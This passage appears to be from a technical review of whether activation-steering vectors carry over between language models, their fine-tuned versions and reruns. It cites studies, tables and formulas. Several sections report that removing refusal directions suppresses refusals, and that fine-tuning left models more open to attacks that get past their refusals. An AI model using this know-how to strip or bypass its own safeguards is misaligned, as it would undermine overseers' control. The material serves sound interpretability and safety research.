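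Accuracy can exaggerate such a split, because a small change in a model's probabilities can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the loss, which changes smoothly, and still found two clusters. They confirmed this with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the data are from the closest single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). Runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B didn't split at 10%, but they did at lower shares of MMLU data. Using a larger model may therefore only change the share at which runs diverge.

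When some training runs succeed and others fail, the results can be described by the probability that a run succeeds and the mean score of successful runs. The overall mean combines these and can mislead. On a counting task, mean accuracy across all runs fell over some ranges of model size, but the mean among successful runs did not.

These experiments measured the models' capabilities rather than their responses to an intervention, and in the Qwen runs most of the weights started out identical. Still, an intervention that relies on a capability is unlikely to work in a copy that never acquired it. A capability whose scores form two peaks across copies is therefore one plausible cause of a situation like the ten-copy example.

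### Pooled recipes across different models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) is the widest test of pooled recipes. It took three methods that earlier researchers had demonstrated on a handful of models and applied them to up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

The first method, DoLa, compares the model's next-word probabilities at the final layer with those at an earlier layer and favours words whose probability has risen. It assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually through the network. Da Silva and colleagues tested it on ten models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit plausible falsehoods, it raised the accuracy of Llama 1 7B from 26% to 32%, but most of the other models improved little or not at all, and Qwen 2 72B dropped from 44% to 39%. In the models they examined, the probabilities of right and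 wrong answers rose sharply at the same layer, so the comparison with early layers provided little information.

The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, try to replace worked examples in a prompt. A researcher gives the model several examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and records its activations. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, which the researcher adds at one layer when the model sees a new question without examples. A task vector is a whole activation, which replaces the one at the chosen layer. Da Silva and colleagues tried these on 11 tasks and divided the steered accuracy by the accuracy with five examples in the prompt. The table gives the share of model-task combinations that reached each level:

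| Method | At least 50% of five-example accuracy | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, original settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, after a search over settings | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% | 16% |

These figures use the best layer for each model and task, so using one fixed layer could not have done better. The best layer varied widely, and some models didn't respond at any layer. The number of attention heads needed for a function vector also varied. On the capitals task, Mistral-7B-v0.3 needed 128 before the vector had any effect, whereas earlier work on GPT-J had suggested that about ten were enough. Further training of the same base model had no consistent effect either, since post-trained models did better on average with function vectors and worse with task vectors.

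Researchers could adjust a recipe for differences like these if the differences followed from a visible property of the model, such as its number of layers or vocabulary size. Da Silva and colleagues compared many such properties and found no pattern that explained the failures. Task vectors did work reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters.

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, provide a smaller comparison of steering layers. They studied how sharply a model's output reacts to small changes in a steering vector, and filtered mean-difference vectors to keep only the directions with the mildest reactions. The table shows the layer at which the filtered vector worked best, with relative depth in brackets:

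| Target behaviour | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 21 (0.75) | 16 (0.50) | 15 (0.47) |
| Correcting the user's misconceptions | 14 (0.50) | 14 (0.44) | 19 (0.59) |
| Respectful replies to provocation | 10 (0.36) | 20 (0.63) | 21 (0.66) |
| Refusing harmful requests | 20 (0.71) | 10 (0.31) | 8 (0.25) |

The average of the twelve depths is 0.51, and advice such as "steer at mid-depth" rests on averages like this. Only five of the twelve are within 0.1 of it. Some of the variation comes from the study's design. Azizi and colleagues tried three layers for each combination, but not always the same three. For refusal in Mistral-7B they tried only layers 8, 10 and 12, so the best layer they found couldn't have been in the upper half. The table also doesn't show how much worse the other layers were.

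Both studies compare different models, using vectors derived separately for each. Copies of a single model should normally differ less than models from 14 families do, so these results give a rough upper limit on how badly a pooled recipe is likely to fail among copies, though they don't measure that failure directly.

### When pooling helps

Even in the ten-copy example, pooling is useful if the researcher keeps the whole profile and not only its peak. The ten sweeps show that only layers 10 and 14 are worth trying, which in a 32-layer model leaves two layers to test instead of 32. Testing both in each copy and keeping the better one gives an effect of 0.8 in every copy, compared with an average of 0.48 from always using layer 10.

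Pooling can also show which settings have to be right. In the lobster simulations of Prinz and colleagues, the seventh connection exceeded 3 nanosiemens (a unit of electrical conductance) in only 0.1% of the successful versions, although they had tested values up to 100. A single working circuit could not have shown that this connection needed to be weak while the other six could vary freely. A rule of thumb can also be good enough without finding the best layer. In nearly all the chat models that Armstrong and colleagues tested, a layer halfway up the model was adequate for refusal, even though the best layers for refusal in the table above are far from the middle.

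When copies are alike, averaging mainly removes noise. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested language models on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training configurations, with three seeds for each. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020, or about one percentage point of accuracy for a model well above chance. In a tenth of cases, though, the gap was more than 0.160, or roughly eight points. The score also compresses differences near chance. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured cognitive biases in models fine-tuned on the same data with three seeds. Scores varied moderately between seeds, but their averages across seeds correlated strongly with the scores of the original fully fine-tuned model.

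How similar the copies are may depend on model size. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of models trained from different seeds. The predictions agreed early in training and then diverged. Those of larger models later converged again, but those of the smallest models never did. The predictions also agreed more on frequent words and function words than on rare words and content words. Copies that make similar predictions can still have different internal layouts, so researchers would need to compare the layer profiles of individual copies before averaging them, even for large models.

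## Using an intervention on a fine-tuned version of the same model

The customer-service model inherited its internal coordinates from Llama-2-7B-Chat, so a vector from the original model acts on the corresponding coordinates in the fine-tuned one. Whether it has the same effect depends on what fine-tuning changed, and the published results vary sharply between behaviours.

### Truthfulness directions carry over almost completely

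Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested how well directions from base models work in fine-tuned versions. In one experiment, the models labelled short statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", TRUE or FALSE. The researchers derived a difference-of-means truthfulness direction in each model, then added it to turn a FALSE answer into TRUE and subtracted it to do the reverse.

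Let P be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over the false statements. The score for an intervention is

(P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before),

which is the share of the largest possible shift that the intervention achieves. A mirror-image formula covers the true statements. Dividing the base direction's score by the native direction's score gives approximately the recovery R.

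Across six sets of statements, R was between 0.96 and 1.06 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and between 1.00 and 1.03 in the Instruct version of Mistral-7B-v0.3. It was between 1.01 and 1.03 in a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on Tulu 3, a public collection of example conversations. Du and colleagues took the direction from layer 12 and applied it at layers 8 to 12 with the same strength in all the Llama models, so the site and strength carried over along with the direction.

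The task was easy, since the models only had to give a one-word answer after four worked examples. A direction that flips TRUE to FALSE in this setting may not make a model more truthful in conversation.

### Refusal directions often don't

For refusal, Du and colleagues derived each model's direction in the same way, from harmful and harmless requests. They added the direction on 100 harmless prompts, where it should cause refusals, and removed it on 100 harmful prompts, where it should reduce them. They counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I can't" or "I am sorry". The table gives their refusal rates, with recovery calculated from them:

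| Fine-tuned model | Test | Unmodified | Own direction | Base direction | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B-Chat | Adding | 3% | 68% | 27% | 0.37 |
| | Removing | 85% | 4% | 13% | 0.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Adding | 2% | 75% | 9% | 0.10 |
| | Removing | 98% | 0% | 87% | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Adding | 0% | 100% | 8% | 0.08 |
| | Removing | 98% | 1% | 95% | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu version | Adding | 1% | 100% | 85% | 0.85 |
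| | Removing | 99% | 79% | 99% | 0.00 |

Du and colleagues conclude that transfer from base to fine-tuned models is limited, but the removal results are more mixed. In the small Qwen model, removing the base direction had nearly the same effect as removing the model's own direction, while in Gemma and in Llama's Instruct version it changed very little. With 100 prompts per figure, the sampling error is at most about ten percentage points, far too small to explain the difference between models.

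The results for Llama also show that the same parent direction can work in one child and fail in another. Adding it made the Tulu version refuse 85% of harmless prompts and the Instruct version only 8%. Du and colleagues suggest that the Tulu version may simply be more prone to refuse. The Tulu version's recovery of zero for removal is uninformative, because removing even its own direction eliminated only a fifth of the refusals.

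The failure may be partly because removing the direction had little effect even in the Llama base model it came from. That model refused only 21% of harmful prompts, and removing the direction lowered this only to 17%, so there was little reason to expect it to remove refusals in the Instruct version. Adding the direction did work in the base model, raising refusals of harmless prompts from 1% to 59%.

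The prompt format may also have played a part. For the Llama base model, Du and colleagues labelled the turns "User" and "Assistant" in plain text and took the direction from the fourth-last token. For the Instruct version, they used its official chat template and the last token. This could account for some of the difference between the two directions, but it can't be the whole explanation, since both Gemma directions came from the last token at the same layer and the base direction still failed.

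### Finding a direction in a model doesn't show that it has an effect

Researchers had reasons to expect better transfer. Arditi and colleagues (2024) showed that a single direction controls refusal in chat models. According to Xu's *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), they also suggested informally that base models may already learn a related direction that safety training later uses. Du and colleagues cite two further results. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found similar steering vectors for multiple-choice questions in the base and chat versions of Llama 2, and Kissane and colleagues (2024) found that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model can reconstruct the activations of its chat version.

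These findings show that similar directions exist in parent and child, but not that they do the same thing. Let a be an activation and y an output, such as the log-odds of refusing. A direction r is present if the average of a·r differs between harmful and harmless prompts. For a small strength λ, adding the direction changes the output by about

Δy ≈ λ(g·r),

where g is the gradient of y with respect to a, which describes how the later layers respond to each coordinate. Presence therefore depends on the layers before the site, and the effect depends on the layers after it.

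Suppose the two kinds of prompt differ only along the first of two coordinates in both copies, so r = (1, 0). If g is (0, 1) in the parent and (1, 0) in the child, a probe along r separates the prompts equally well in both, but adding r has no effect in the parent and a full effect in the child.

Xu found something similar in Gemma-2. He took seven pairs of base and instruct models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and derived a difference-of-means vector for explaining by analogy from contrasting requests such as "Explain [concept] using an analogy" and "Explain [concept] technically". Another language model rated the answers from 1 to 5 for analogy, fluency and relevance. In the instruct model Gemma-2-9B-IT, the vector raised the combined score from 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors of the same length had no effect. The Gemma-2 base models also had an analogy direction, but steering with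 it hardly changed their scores at any layer.

A base model that struggles to answer questions would score poorly with any vector, so a flat score alone is weak evidence. Xu also measured how far the vector shifted the model's next-token probabilities, which doesn't require good answers. The shift was much smaller in the Gemma-2 base models than in their instruct versions.

In the Qwen-2.5 pairs, the base and instruct vectors had cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.97, compared with 0.37 to 0.66 in the Gemma-2 pairs. Steering also had some effect in the Qwen base models. Xu attributes the difference to training data, since Qwen-2.5's pretraining data included instructions and answers and Gemma-2's reportedly did not. If so, fine-tuning has less to change in Qwen. The high recovery for removing refusals in Qwen-1.5-0.5B-Chat fits this pattern, though that model belongs to an earlier series. With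 only three model families, Xu can't separate the effect of instruction data from other differences between them.

Conversely, a feature can lose its effect during fine-tuning. Xu cites Kerl (2025), who found refusal features in base models that still had counterparts in the instruct versions but no longer influenced the output there. Training can also bypass a component without removing it. According to Du and colleagues, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained to be less toxic kept the vectors that promote toxic text and learned many small offsets that bypassed them. Amplifying or removing such a vector in the fine-tuned model may therefore have little effect, even if the vector's weights are unchanged.

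### Carrying an intervention back to the parent

A direction from a fine-tuned model can work in its parent even when the reverse fails. Du and colleagues cite a second 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues, which found that refusal directions from instruct models work in base models. One possible reason is that instruct models refuse far more often than base models, so there are more refusals to average and the estimate of the direction is cleaner.

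For factual knowledge, however, transfer worked better from the base model to its fine-tuned versions. Du and colleagues gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced its activation at one layer and token with one recorded on a matching true statement about Paris. They then checked whether the answer moved towards TRUE. It almost always did when they put the base model's activation into a fine-tuned version, but often didn't when they did the reverse. They conclude that fine-tuned models can still use the base model's representations of facts but have also developed new ones, which the base model can't use.

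The two results involve different kinds of intervention. An added direction only has to influence one behaviour, while a replaced activation has to supply everything the later layers need at that point. The results therefore don't establish whether transfer is generally safer from parent to child or from child to parent.

### Reasoning vectors and the chat template

The mathematics vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning give a more graded picture. For the transfer tests, they trained one vector for every layer and inserted the whole set into a related model. The table shows recovery in both directions between each base model and its descendants:

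| Base model | Descendant | Base vectors in the descendant | Descendant's vectors in the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Instruct | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Math | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instruct | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Math | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruct | 0.74 | 0.28 |

Every value is positive, and in four of the five pairs the base model's vectors transferred better than the descendant's. However, a higher ratio does not always mean a larger gain. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained only 3.1 percentage points of accuracy from its own vectors, so its ratio of 0.55 corresponds to a gain of 1.7 points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 28 points from its own vectors, so its ratio of 0.32 corresponds to a gain of 9 points.

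The result for Llama depended on the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds the user's question. Sinii and colleagues obtained the 0.74 by giving the Instruct model the base model's plain-text template. When they used a template with special chat markers instead, the Instruct model's own vectors raised its accuracy from 12% to 26%, but the base model's vectors left it at 12%. The Instruct model's vectors, trained with the chat markers, also had almost no effect in the base model. Changing the template thus reduced recovery to about zero in both directions, even though the underlying weights stayed the same.

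How these vectors work may help explain this. Sinii and colleagues found that the last-layer vector in Qwen2.5-Math-7B mainly made the model more likely to start its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of that vector's gain. A vector that acts largely on how an answer starts would likely be sensitive to a template, which changes the text just before the answer. This is only a partial explanation, because the effect was weaker in Llama and vectors at other layers work differently.

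The customer-service team should therefore check whether its new model uses a different system prompt or template from Llama-2-7B-Chat. If it does, the team could run Llama-2-7B-Chat with the new prompt or template to see whether that change alone weakens the vector.

The quality of the original vector also matters. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a vector that reduces unproductive reflection in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. An earlier method, SEAL, locates reflection by searching for words such as "wait". Zhuang and colleagues restarted the model ten times from each of 541 places found by such a search, and at 93.3% of them the model did not reliably reflect again. They kept only the places where it reflected again in at least eight of the ten attempts, and also removed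 directions associated with the content of particular questions.

They then applied the vector unchanged to two other models of the same architecture and size. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

| Model | No steering | SEAL vector | Filtered vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (source) | 60.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 81.6% |
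| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 72.6% | 75.2% | 81.2% |

In DeepScaleR, the SEAL vector added 2.6 points and the filtered vector added 8.6. Someone who had tested only the SEAL vector might have concluded that reflection vectors barely transfer to this model, when much of the problem was noise in the source. The comparison doesn't include vectors derived in the two target models, so recovery can't be calculated. Zhuang and colleagues limited answers to 4,096 tokens and the steered answers were shorter, so some of the gain may also come from models finishing within the limit.

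### Whether the best site moves

Fine-tuning seems to leave many of the sites that matter for a task unchanged. Du and colleagues used their replacement test to map which layers and tokens mattered for judging statements. In Llama-3.1-8B and its two descendants, the subject, the object and the final token mattered most. The maps of parent and child correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. Before comparing the maps, they set the lower half of the score range to zero, so the correlations mainly describe the strongest positions. Even at those positions, parent and child sometimes differed by as much as half of the scale.

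Individual neurons also tend to keep their roles. In the last layer of each model, Du and colleagues identified ten "entropy neurons", which adjust how confident the model is without changing which token it ranks first. In each of the five parent-child pairs, 8 to 10 of these neurons were the same in both models. Du and colleagues identified them from the weights and didn't switch them off, so this again shows that the neurons are present in both models but not that they have the same effect.

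For refusal, the evidence on layers conflicts. Du and colleagues selected the most effective layer and token separately in each model, and the layer was identical in parent and child in all three families. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, compared chat models with versions that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The selected layer moved in four of the five:

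| Parent | Fine-tuned for | Layer in parent | Layer in child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Medicine | 14 | 13 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Law | 14 | 12 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Finance | 14 | 12 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Medicine | 31 | 21 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Finance | 31 | 31 |

Fine-tuning may not have caused all of these shifts. Both studies used the selection procedure of Arditi and colleagues on Gemma-2-9B-it, but Du and colleagues selected layer 23 and Chhabra and colleagues selected layer 31. They used different sets of harmful prompts. If the choice of prompts can move the selected layer by eight in a single model, a shift of one or two layers after fine-tuning is weak evidence of a real change, and even the shift from 31 to 21 is uncertain evidence.

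Chhabra and colleagues then tested whether the layer matters when the direction comes from the parent. Fine-tuning had left the medical model more vulnerable to attacks that try to get past its refusals. To restore them, they edited weight matrices in one layer according to

W′ = W + α r rᵀW,

where r is a refusal direction and α sets the strength. If the original matrix produces the output h, the edited one produces h + α(r·h)r. Instead of adding a fixed vector, the edit amplifies whatever the layer already writes along r. The table shows how often two kinds of attack succeeded, so lower values are better:

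| Direction from | Layer | Optimised text added to the prompt | Altered sampling, no chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 31% | 18.4% |
| Parent | 13 | 4% | 10.8% |
| Parent | 14 | 20% | 11.6% |
| Child | 13 | 25% | 16.4% |
| Child | 14 | 27% | 18.6% |

The best combination was the parent's direction at the child's layer. Moving the direction by one layer raised the first attack's success rate from 4% to 20%. On two easier tests, every version in the table failed at most 3.2% of the time. The comparison covers only one fine-tuned model, so this combination is worth trying but may not be the best in general.

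Surprisingly, the parent's direction beat the child's own. For the first attack, the recovery formula gives R = (31 − 4)/(31 − 25) = 4.5 at layer 13, mainly because the native direction was weak. Chhabra and colleagues traced the difference to token position. The selection procedure had taken the parent's direction from the last token of the prompt and the child's from the fifth-last. At the last token, where the model is about to begin its answer, the edit along the parent's direction responded much more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones, while the edit along the child's barely distinguished them. A native direction taken from the last token might have done better, in which case the parent's advantage would come from the choice of token.

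They also investigated why refusal had weakened. In the medical model, layer 13 wrote about a quarter less along each refusal direction than in the parent. Changes to layer 13's own weights explained almost none of this drop, so earlier layers must have been sending it a weaker signal. The layer where an intervention works best therefore isn't necessarily the layer where fine-tuning weakened refusal.

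Comparing the best layers of two copies is only useful if the intervention works in both. Xu selected the layer with the highest score on 100 prompts in each model. In a Gemma-2 base model, no layer made much difference, so which layer scored highest may have been mostly chance. A large gap between that layer and the instruct version's best layer wouldn't show that the best place to intervene had moved.

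### Adjusting the strength

Strength is the least tested of the three settings, because most researchers tune it separately in every model. Du and colleagues left it unchanged for truthfulness and saw no loss. Chhabra and colleagues tuned it for each fine-tuned model, choosing α between 0.07 and 0.10 for the attention weights in the three Llama-2 versions and 0.01 in both Gemma-2 versions. In Xu's study, the best strength was 1.0 for all three Gemma-2 instruct models, 1.5 for Llama-3.1 and at least 2.0 for the three Qwen-2.5 models. These results suggest that the best strength varies more between model families than within them, so the parent's value is a sensible starting point for a fine-tuned copy.

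A team might try to compensate for a rotated direction by increasing the strength. Suppose the carried and native vectors have the same length and a cosine of c, and only the part along the native vector produces the wanted behaviour. Restoring that part to full size requires 1/c times the strength, which also adds an unwanted perpendicular part of size

√(1 − c²) / c

relative to the native vector. For c = 0.95, as in the Qwen-2.5 pairs, this is 0.33. For c = 0.5, within the range of the Gemma-2 pairs, it is 1.73, and the vector as a whole is twice as long as the native one.

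At 1.5 times the normal strength, the quality of Gemma-2's steered answers collapsed even with its own vector. An early version of Xu's vector also caused severe repetition at high strengths, partly because it contained a push towards the word "Imagine", which he then removed. Increasing the strength of a badly rotated vector is therefore likely to degrade the text before it restores the behaviour, so it would be better to derive a new vector in the child.

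### Side effects and further training

An intervention carried over to a fine-tuned model can achieve its aim and still make the model worse. Chhabra and colleagues compared ways of strengthening refusal in their five fine-tuned models by counting how often the models refused 1,000 harmless instructions. Adding a refusal vector to the activations raised that rate by 89 to 99 percentage points. Such an intervention would look completely successful if it were tested only on harmful prompts.

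Their own method restricts the edit to the outputs that are most active on harmful prompts. It replaces r·h with r·Πh, where Π projects the layer's output onto those active directions. False refusals then changed by between −0.8 and 1.3 points. The success rate of attacks with added text fell in all five models, from 66% to 1% in the finance version of Gemma-2 but only from 62% to 47% in the finance version of Llama-2. The comparison depends partly on how strongly each rival method was applied, since a weaker vector would also have caused fewer false refusals.

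Other abilities changed less predictably. In the finance version of Gemma-2, which had the largest gains in safety, accuracy fell by 5 points on a set of yes/no questions and by 3.5 on a test of logical inference. In conversations of several turns, its score for remembering earlier instructions dropped from 29% to 13%, while the medical version's rose from 10% to 24%. Chhabra and colleagues saw no consistent trend and cautioned that all the models scored poorly on this test. The customer-service team could likewise test whether the corrigibility vector makes the model worse at answering customers, since the original multiple-choice questions don't measure this.

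An intervention may also stop working after another round of fine-tuning. A vector added at run time stays the same, but the layers that respond to it can change. Further training can also overwrite an edit to the weights. Chhabra and colleagues evaluated their edited models without training them further, but their analysis suggests that an edit could weaken even if later training left it untouched. The edit adds α(r·Πh)r, so its contribution is proportional to r·Πh, the signal that reaches it. If another round of training reduced r·Πh by a quarter, roughly the loss they measured along refusal directions in the medical model, the edit's contribution would also shrink by a quarter.

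## Fine-tuned copies of one base compared with each other

Suppose the customer-service team repeats its fine-tuning run, or trains one version for billing and another for technical support, and wants to use one intervention in all the fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat. These copies inherit the base model's coordinates and head numbers, but separate training runs can still lead them to do the same job in different ways.

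### A hundred BERT models with nearly the same score

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times on the same task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Every run started from the same BERT weights. Only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT varied.

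On new examples of the same kind, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two of them agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a test set designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if it uses the same words, so that "the doctor visited the lawyer" would imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On examples of this type, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. On five of the six main categories in HANS, accuracy was fairly consistent across models.

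McCoy and colleagues suggest that training has many solutions that fit the data equally well, and that which one a run reaches depends on chance. Later work supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues (2022) found that the models that relied on word overlap and the models that used syntax lie in separate basins, meaning that moving from one group's weights to the other's requires passing through weights that perform worse. Two runs that start from the same base can therefore end up in different basins.

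These studies compared behaviour and weights and didn't test interventions, but they suggest one way transfer could fail. Suppose a researcher finds and removes a direction that drives the word-overlap shortcut in a model with 0% accuracy. The same ablation will have a smaller effect in a sibling that scores 66%, even if the direction is identical, because the sibling relies less on the shortcut. The native effect will be smaller too, which makes recovery harder to measure.

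Differences between reruns can also look larger than they are, because each test set is a limited sample. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimated figure for an unlimited test set was only 0.21. Most of the variation came from which test examples each run happened to get right. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation reflected real differences in quality between runs.

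Reruns of current models can differ by as much. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model with about 4 billion parameters active at a time to reason in Greek, and trained one configuration with three seeds:

| Measure | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.2 | 68.7 | 76.4 |
| Logic score | 56.2 | 35.6 | 54.0 |
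| Answers not in the requested format | 10% | 41% | 3% |
| Greek share of the reasoning text | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The range of 7.7 points was larger than any difference between recipes that they were trying to explain. They calculated that detecting the largest of these differences, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per recipe. The language of the reasoning, which the fine-tuning was meant to change, was the same in all three runs. In both studies, the runs matched in the behaviour that the training data directly taught and differed in other behaviour. An intervention aimed at the taught behaviour is therefore a better candidate for reuse between reruns than one aimed at a side effect.

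### The rerun band

Chen and colleagues measured how much a model's internals differ between reruns of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B to call software functions, using LoRA on 900 examples for 29 steps. They then repeated the run four times with new seeds, which changed both the initial LoRA weights and the data order.

To compare the models, they built a co-activation graph for each. They ran 500 passages of general text through the model and recorded the activations at the last token in layers 14 and 22. A sparse autoencoder trained on the base model translated these into features. For a feature i at layer 14 and a feature j at layer 22, the connection has the weight

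w_ij = average over prompts of z_i(x) · z_j(x),

where z is how strongly a feature is active on prompt x. The average counts only the 2,000 largest products for each prompt. The 10,000 connections with the largest weights are the edges of the graph. Because every model is analysed with the same dictionary, the seed dependence of sparse autoencoders doesn't affect the comparison.

The distance between two graphs is D = 1 − J, where J is the Jaccard overlap of their edges. The rerun band is the range of distances between runs that differ only in their seed. A fine-tuned model lies outside the band if it is further from the base than any two reruns are from each other. Chen and colleagues applied the same test to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and to a light form of reinforcement learning called GRPO:

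| Model and training | Distance between reruns | Distance from the base | Runs outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, supervised | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
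| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly changed the graph more than a change of seed did. But in Qwen3-1.7B, the distance between two fine-tuning reruns was more than half the distance from either one to the base. Someone who compares the base with a single fine-tuned model will therefore mistake some quirks of that run for general effects of fine-tuning.

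The distances also show how much of their change the runs share. If two graphs of N edges differ by x edges each, then D = 2x/(N + x). For supervised fine-tuning in Qwen3-1.7B, the middle of each range corresponds to about 305 edges changed from the base and 185 edges different between two reruns. If the runs had changed entirely separate edges, they would differ by 2 × 305 = 610, so two runs share about 1 − 185/610, or 70%, of their changes. The baseline for this share is 50% rather than zero, because three equally distant graphs would also give 50%. By the same calculation, supervised runs of Llama-3.1-8B share about 73% of their changes, while DPO and GRPO runs share close to 50%.

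For DPO, the number of runs outside the band went from three to one and back to three as training got longer, while the average distance from the base stayed about the same. Chen and colleagues conclude that the distances are at the edge of the band and that the counts aren't evidence of an effect of longer training. For GRPO, they couldn't distinguish the effect of training from the variation between runs. The GRPO band is less clean than the others because it combines runs of different lengths and includes one run with a different reward.

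### Why four reruns give at best 1 in 5

Chen and colleagues put the average distance for supervised fine-tuning at 17.8 standard deviations above the average distance between reruns. However large the gap is, four reruns can support only a weak statistical guarantee. If fine-tuning changes the graph no more than a rerun does, the base behaves like one more run, so there are k + 1 interchangeable models, where k is the number of reruns.

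Call a model the odd one out if all its distances to the others are larger than every distance among the others. The base was the odd one out in both supervised experiments. The chance of this happening by accident follows in three steps:

1. Two models can't both be the odd one out. If A and B both were, take a third model C. Because A is the odd one out, A is further from C than B is. Because B is the odd one out, B is further from C than A is. Both can't be true.
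2. At most one of the k + 1 models can therefore be the odd one out.
3. The models are interchangeable, so each has the same chance of being it. The chance for the base is at most 1/(k + 1).

With four reruns, the smallest possible p-value is 1/5, however large the distance. The four reruns give six pairwise distances, but these don't lower the limit because they all come from the same four models. Reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 takes 19 reruns, all closer to each other than to the base. Chen and colleagues later ran 20 supervised runs, and all fell outside the band, for a p-value of at most 1/21. With only two public checkpoints from one recipe, the smallest possible p-value is 1/3.

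Comparing two recipes with each other takes fewer resources. At 29 steps, all four seeded supervised runs were further from the base than all four DPO runs. Only two of the 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four separate the distances completely, so if the runs were interchangeable, the chance of this result would be at most 1/35. Chen and colleagues calculated this after seeing the results. They also used a learning rate ten times lower for DPO, which may explain much of the gap.

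The limit depends on treating the base as one more run, although all the runs started from it. This assumption is a convenient model of "no effect" but doesn't describe how the checkpoints were produced.

### What a distance between graphs leaves open

An edge in the graph means that two features tend to be active together, not that one causes the other. Most of the edges that supervised fine-tuning removed led to a single feature at layer 22, which is active on numbers, whitespace and markup. When Chen and colleagues switched off the features at the other end of those edges, the effect on this feature was no weaker in the fine-tuned model than in the base.

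Chen and colleagues also tested whether the changed parts of the graph affect the output, using 4,816 new prompts. With graphs of 10,000 edges, disrupting the features found only in the fine-tuned model's graph changed its output 12 times as much on average as disrupting random features that were active equally often. The median ratio was 3.5. These features therefore matter, but they may have mattered just as much before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had created a new mechanism, they should have become more important relative to the features found only in the base model's graph. With 5,000 and 10,000 edges, they became less important. With 2,000 edges, the test failed a quality check that the researchers had set in advance. They therefore claim that the structure changed in a reproducible way, but they don't claim that the mechanism changed.

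A model inside the band may still have changed. A change that all the runs share can be too small to stand out from the differences between them, and some changes that matter for behaviour may not appear in the graph. GRPO raised accuracy on the function-calling task by 36 percentage points in a test of 100 questions, even though its graphs were indistinguishable from those of reruns. The two results don't conflict, because the graphs came from general text and the accuracy came from the task. A result inside the band means only that no difference was detected, so a team can't use it as evidence that an intervention will carry over.

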